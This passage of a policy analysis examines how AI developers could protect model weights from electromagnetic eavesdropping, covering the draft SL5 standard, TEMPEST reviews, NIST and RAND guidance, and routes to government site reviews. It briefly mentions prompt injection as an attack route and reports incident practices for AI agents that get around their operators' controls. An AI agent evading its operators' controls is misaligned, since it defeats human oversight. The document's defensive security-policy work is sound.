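The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and has treated a failure to encrypt customers' data as unfair. A federal appeals court upheld its authority over data security in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. This power would do little for model weights, because it protects customers from a company's poor security and the weights are the company's own property. Encryption, the FTC's usual demand, also doesn't protect weights while a processor is using them. The FTC might have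 a stronger case against a developer that advertised its data halls as safe from eavesdropping without testing them.

The FCC can set standards that make home electronics less susceptible to radio interference, but those standards concern signals coming into a device. Its separate emissions limits apply to data center equipment, but in the earlier estimate, a hall full of servers that barely met those limits was still detectable from a kilometer away.

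The question was about manufacturers, so the answer does not settle what the government could require of a data center's owner. According to WilmerHale, the main federal security rules that already affect commercial data centers are reviews of foreign investment and real estate, a Justice Department data security program, and export controls. None of these is aimed at emanations.

The government also doesn't treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a status that gives industries such as energy a designated federal agency to work with. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), this leaves AI companies without an official channel for sharing information and without suitable protection standards. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal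 baselines for physical security. Those baselines could include a rule on distance or testing, but the designation alone would not create a TEMPEST review or train anyone to conduct one.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard, version 0.1, seems to be the only version published so far. It adapts the government's rules for SCIFs to AI companies. It replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information", which covers the most capable models and the research secrets that would help an adversary build similar ones.

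Thiergart and colleagues use the term Red Zone for any area where people or machines may process or store this information. Every Red Zone must have radio shielding and its own power conditioning, meant to keep signals from leaving along the power line. Wireless devices are banned. Racks that run the protected models also need shielded enclosures.

The rule also applies to offices, because any computer with network access to protected information has to be in a Red Zone. A CTTA might well reach the same conclusion about a rented floor in a San Francisco tower, since strangers work on the floors above and below. Jaikaran and Benson cite experiments in which researchers recovered keystrokes from keyboard emanations (2009) and screen contents from video cable emanations (2020). A password or a page of research notes may be much easier to recover than anything from a GPU hall. The draft's network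 has no outside connections, so a thief with a password would still need a way to reach it.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the finished site. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is reason to doubt that it does, because that person works for a company that loses money every month the hall stands empty. In the Air Force, by contrast, a CTTA at a separate headquarters checks the work of the base that wants to use the system.

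### An equipment test applied to buildings

According to the draft, the countermeasures must follow NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 equipment-testing standard titled *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics*. Laboratories use it to measure what a machine emits and decide whether that is acceptable.

A security officer could use a laboratory test standard to have a server tested, but it isn't suited to deciding how much signal the walls of a data hall must block, because that depends on how close an eavesdropper can get. The officer may also have trouble obtaining a complete and current text, since the government classifies its standard as Confidential. The draft's reference list links to a copy of the 1992 document on a third-party website.

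For racks, the draft cites a more suitable document, NSA's specification for shielded enclosures. But it leaves open whether racks must meet the full specification or a reduced one, and which TEMPEST zone class a Red Zone should have.

A single set of answers to these questions probably can't cover every site. In the earlier estimates, a server's signal was about 2 dB above thermal noise 200 meters from a steel-framed building, but about 49 dB above it 3 meters from the server in a shared hall. Reducing the signal to the noise level would take that much extra shielding at each site. Both sites would also need a margin because averaging can recover signals below the noise, but their shielding requirements would still differ by about 47 dB.

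The draft therefore departs from the case-by-case approach the government adopted in the 1980s. A CTTA can find that a site needs no countermeasures, but the draft has no step for making that finding. It says that fences and controlled areas should inform the choice of site, and that builders should design in the countermeasures "to the maximum extent practicable". A security officer could read some flexibility into that phrase, but it would depend on what builders can manage rather than what the site needs.

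### The case for building the protection in first

The main argument for the draft's approach is that developers cannot add secure buildings at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues, who make this argument, want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. RAND made a similar point about weight security in general in 2024, calling for investments to start immediately. Lining a working data hall with metal would mean moving the servers out, or at least having outside crews work around them for months.

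A threat assessment is also less useful against the attacker they assume, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with that much money could buy the farm next to almost any campus, so finding that the current farmer is harmless would provide little assurance.

Developers also have far fewer sites to protect than the Defense Department's contractors did, so unnecessary shielding would waste less money relative to the value of what the sites contain.

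These are good reasons to review a site early and assume a capable adversary, but weaker reasons to put the same shielding everywhere. Even an attacker with a billion dollars who buys the neighboring farm can get no closer than the fence, so the distance from the fence to the hall still provides protection.

A developer could also prepare a building for shielding without paying for all of it at once. Builders could install the metal layer under the floor during construction, since it is probably the hardest part to add later. They could also bring pipes and cables in through a few planned openings, with nonconductive pipe sections and room for filters, and reinforce the frame to carry metal panels. The developer could then test the first hall with a model running and decide whether to buy the panels. This would preserve most of the option the drafters want, though the panels would still take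 time to install.

The task force seems to be developing its rules further. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop lists a talk on "AI705" by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft. AI705 is an overlay on ICD 705, meaning a set of changes that adapts the standard to a particular use, and it covers emanation protection for AI data centers. Its text does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether it adds a site review.

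### Guidance from NIST, RAND and others

NIST may eventually write rules for the building itself. In their July 2026 draft on AI data centers, Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a "correlative initiative", which does not seem to have published anything yet. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026.

The workshop agenda gives some idea of where the commercial standard is heading. Tomlinson, of NIST's AI center, spoke about a framework for an AI data center security standard, and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3. One discussion group covered facility construction and physical security. According to NIST, a Defense Department supercomputing program helped organize the event. An official from ODNI, which issues the rules for SCIFs, gave the opening remarks. So the agencies that understand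 TEMPEST reviews are at least in contact with the people writing the commercial standard.

A NIST standard would be voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that federal purchasing rules already require contractors to follow an earlier NIST publication, SP 800-53. If the companion effort produced a site review procedure, agencies could put it into their contracts in the same way.

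NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls, already includes one for emanations, which the SL5 draft quotes. The control directs organizations to follow national emissions policy according to the information's "security category or classification". This gives a developer with unclassified weights little guidance, since the national policy is built around classified information. Someone still has to decide which level of secrecy the weights should be treated as having, because the control doesn't specify one.

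The Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of a data center that trains frontier models with common security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a type of audit that many cloud companies use. It found the same weakness across data center standards, which rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. Until there is a standard for AI, the foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay.

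Newer AI standards don't necessarily fill the gap. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification from a European standards body that calls for protecting models while processors are using them. The measures the article lists are encryption, integrity checks and keeping tenants' work separate on shared chips, rather than controls on emanations.

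RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that would run trained models for national security and emergency response. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. RAND says operators could build such sites today if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access.

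A data diode stops someone from copying the weights out over a network cable, but it doesn't stop a server from radiating. Tight control of physical access helps by keeping receivers out of the hall. Fixed software, however, could make eavesdropping from outside easier, because a model that runs the same way for a year lets an eavesdropper collect many more matching recordings to average than one replaced every month. An operator that builds one of these centers should have the site reviewed as well as the circuits.

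### Five routes to a review

A commercial site could get a review in at least five ways. Some entries in this table are inferences from how existing rules work, especially where the route would need a new program.

| Route | Legal basis | Who pays | Access to secret threat data | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Existing TEMPEST and purchasing rules | The agency, through the contract price | Yes, through the agency's CTTA | It covers only the sites used for the contract |
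| Classifying the weights | The executive order on classified information, if the government owns or controls the weights | Mostly the developer, unless it has a contract | Yes, for cleared staff who need it | The developer could hardly sell the model to the public |
| Voluntary CTTA service | Probably a new agreement or new authority | The government, unless Congress allows fees | The CTTA sees it, and the company gets the conclusions | CTTAs are scarce, and developers can decline |
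| Export license conditions | Export control law | The exporter or the site's operator | Officials can use it to set the conditions | It does nothing for sites in the United States |
| Licensed private reviewer | None yet for a license, though anyone can hire an engineer | The developer | No, unless the government clears and briefs the reviewer | The reviewer depends on the company for work |

#### Government contracts

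A contract is the easiest route because the existing rules already cover a company that runs a national security system for an agency.

Extending the review is difficult because the same model can run in many places at once. Suppose a developer has ten halls and runs its best model for the Pentagon in one of them. A CTTA reviews that hall and the developer shields it. If the other nine serve the same weights to ordinary customers, an eavesdropper will target the least protected of them.

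The Pentagon could require protection wherever the weights are stored or used, but it would then pay to protect a commercial product, and the developer might prefer to give up the contract. The requirement makes more sense for a model the developer has adapted with government data and runs only for the government.

#### Classifying the weights

The president's executive order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it, so a company's own weights normally don't qualify. A separate law covers nuclear weapons information even when a private person produces it, but that law was not written for ordinary AI models.

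If Congress changed the law so that officials could classify the weights of a frontier model, everyone with access to them would need a clearance, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers at AI companies. Every hall that ran the model would become a classified facility, including those serving the public. This would be a very burdensome way to obtain a site review, which might still find that the site needed no countermeasures.

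Classification is more plausible for a model the developer never sells. The SL5 drafters' main example is a developer whose best model does AI research inside the company. Such a model might run in only a few halls and have no outside users. But the clearances would still slow the research, and a developer competing with foreign companies would have good reason to resist classification.

#### A voluntary CTTA service

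Under a voluntary service, a developer would ask the government for a review the way a New Zealand agency asks GCSB. NSA already gives AI companies other kinds of security advice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls.

A June 2026 executive order might offer a way to extend the review to commercial sites. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this access depends on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". The order also required officials to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities,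 according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

If an agency tested a model on a classified system, the TEMPEST rules would cover the government's copy of the weights but not the original in the developer's data hall. The developer could reasonably ask for a review of its own site in return for giving the government early access to the model, and the government would have an interest in agreeing.

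Staffing would limit such a service, because CTTAs need years of experience and classified facilities would probably come first. But a CTTA is allowed to validate someone else's review. Private engineers could therefore make the measurements and draw up the maps, and the CTTA could check their work against the secret threat data. A service that reassessed each of 30 sites every three years would need only ten validations a year.

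The CTTA could also give the developer the conclusion without the intelligence behind it, for example by telling them to treat everything beyond the eastern fence as hostile. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a voluntary framework for sharing intelligence with the relevant companies. That sharing could include warnings of this kind.

Some information might help companies even if it were public. In their March 2026 letter, Wyden and Brown asked GAO whether the government could release more information to help the private sector while protecting government sources and methods. A table of distances and equipment classes like Germany's would be a good candidate for release because it need not name any country or site.

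Some developers would still hesitate to invite an intelligence agency into their buildings. NSA also spies on foreign governments, so a developer's foreign customers might doubt that NSA staff came only to measure radio signals. A developer could reduce this worry by having its own engineers take all the measurements and sending the CTTA only the results, though the CTTA would then have to trust those results.

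#### Export license conditions

The Commerce Department could refuse to license chips for a foreign data center until someone had reviewed the site. The department would have the most influence before the chips shipped, when changes to the building are also cheapest.

IAPS similarly proposes that the department use export licenses, or authorizations for approved foreign users, to discourage data centers from buying components from China. A condition about the building would take the same approach further.

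The July 2026 exemption for the UAE has made this route harder there, because the department would have to add a review requirement to the exemption. The department would also need help from a CTTA or another specialist, because its export control officers monitor goods and buyers, not radio signals. An export condition would not cover a campus in Texas, even if its neighbors were more worrying than those of a campus in Abu Dhabi.

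#### Licensed private reviewers

A developer can hire a radio engineer today, but outsiders have little reason to trust the resulting review. A license would set minimum qualifications and could be withdrawn for poor work. The EU Council's guidelines for accrediting private TEMPEST companies are a precedent.

A private reviewer would know a lot about the building but little about the threat, so they might assume the worst and recommend unnecessary shielding. A reviewer who hoped to be hired again might instead recommend too little.

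*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a structured method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for planning the defense of an AI data center against a hostile state. The method starts with the losses the owner cannot accept and traces the control failures that could lead to them. It would make a private reviewer's reasoning easier to check, but Comer and Young found that they could refine a plan accurately only with the help of subject experts. The people who know the most about foreign capabilities to collect emanations work for governments, so a method cannot fully replace access to them.

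A combination looks more workable than any single route. Licensed engineers would conduct the reviews at the developers' expense, and CTTAs would validate them. Agencies that buy AI services could require a validated review in their contracts, and the Commerce Department could require one for sensitive sites abroad. This would leave out a developer that sold nothing to the government and built only in the United States, unless Congress required reviews or the developer's insurers and investors asked for them.

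### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Many security engineers would probably spend the money on other defenses. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations as one of many ways to attack an AI developer, along with badly configured systems, forgotten copies of sensitive data, compromised suppliers, and prompts that trick a system into running an attacker's code. Most of the others require less specialized equipment and can yield an exact copy of the weights.

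A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing its weights through its network or an insider, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing them through emanations. If it spent $50 million on better network and insider defenses, it would cut the larger risk by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. Even if the same money bought perfect shielding, it would remove only the 0.1 percent risk, so the other defenses would reduce risk 20 times as much.

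On the same assumptions, shielding becomes equally good value only once the developer has cut its network and insider risk to 0.5 percent. In practice that point might come sooner, because some attackers who are shut out of the network would turn to emanations.

The objection is weaker against a review. Suppose a review costs $500,000 and leads the developer to choose a better plot, which halves the risk from emanations. That reduces risk by 0.05 points for a hundredth of the money, or two and a half times the reduction per dollar from the network defenses. This benefit depends on the review changing a decision, so it has to happen before the developer buys the land. A review of a finished hall that nobody intends to move or alter could be worth nothing.

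The real figures are unknown, and a developer that thinks the risk from emanations is closer to one in a million would be right to ignore it. A developer that takes the risk seriously but has weak network security could pay for a site review, include the cheap measures that are hard to add later, and spend the rest of the $50 million on its network and staff.
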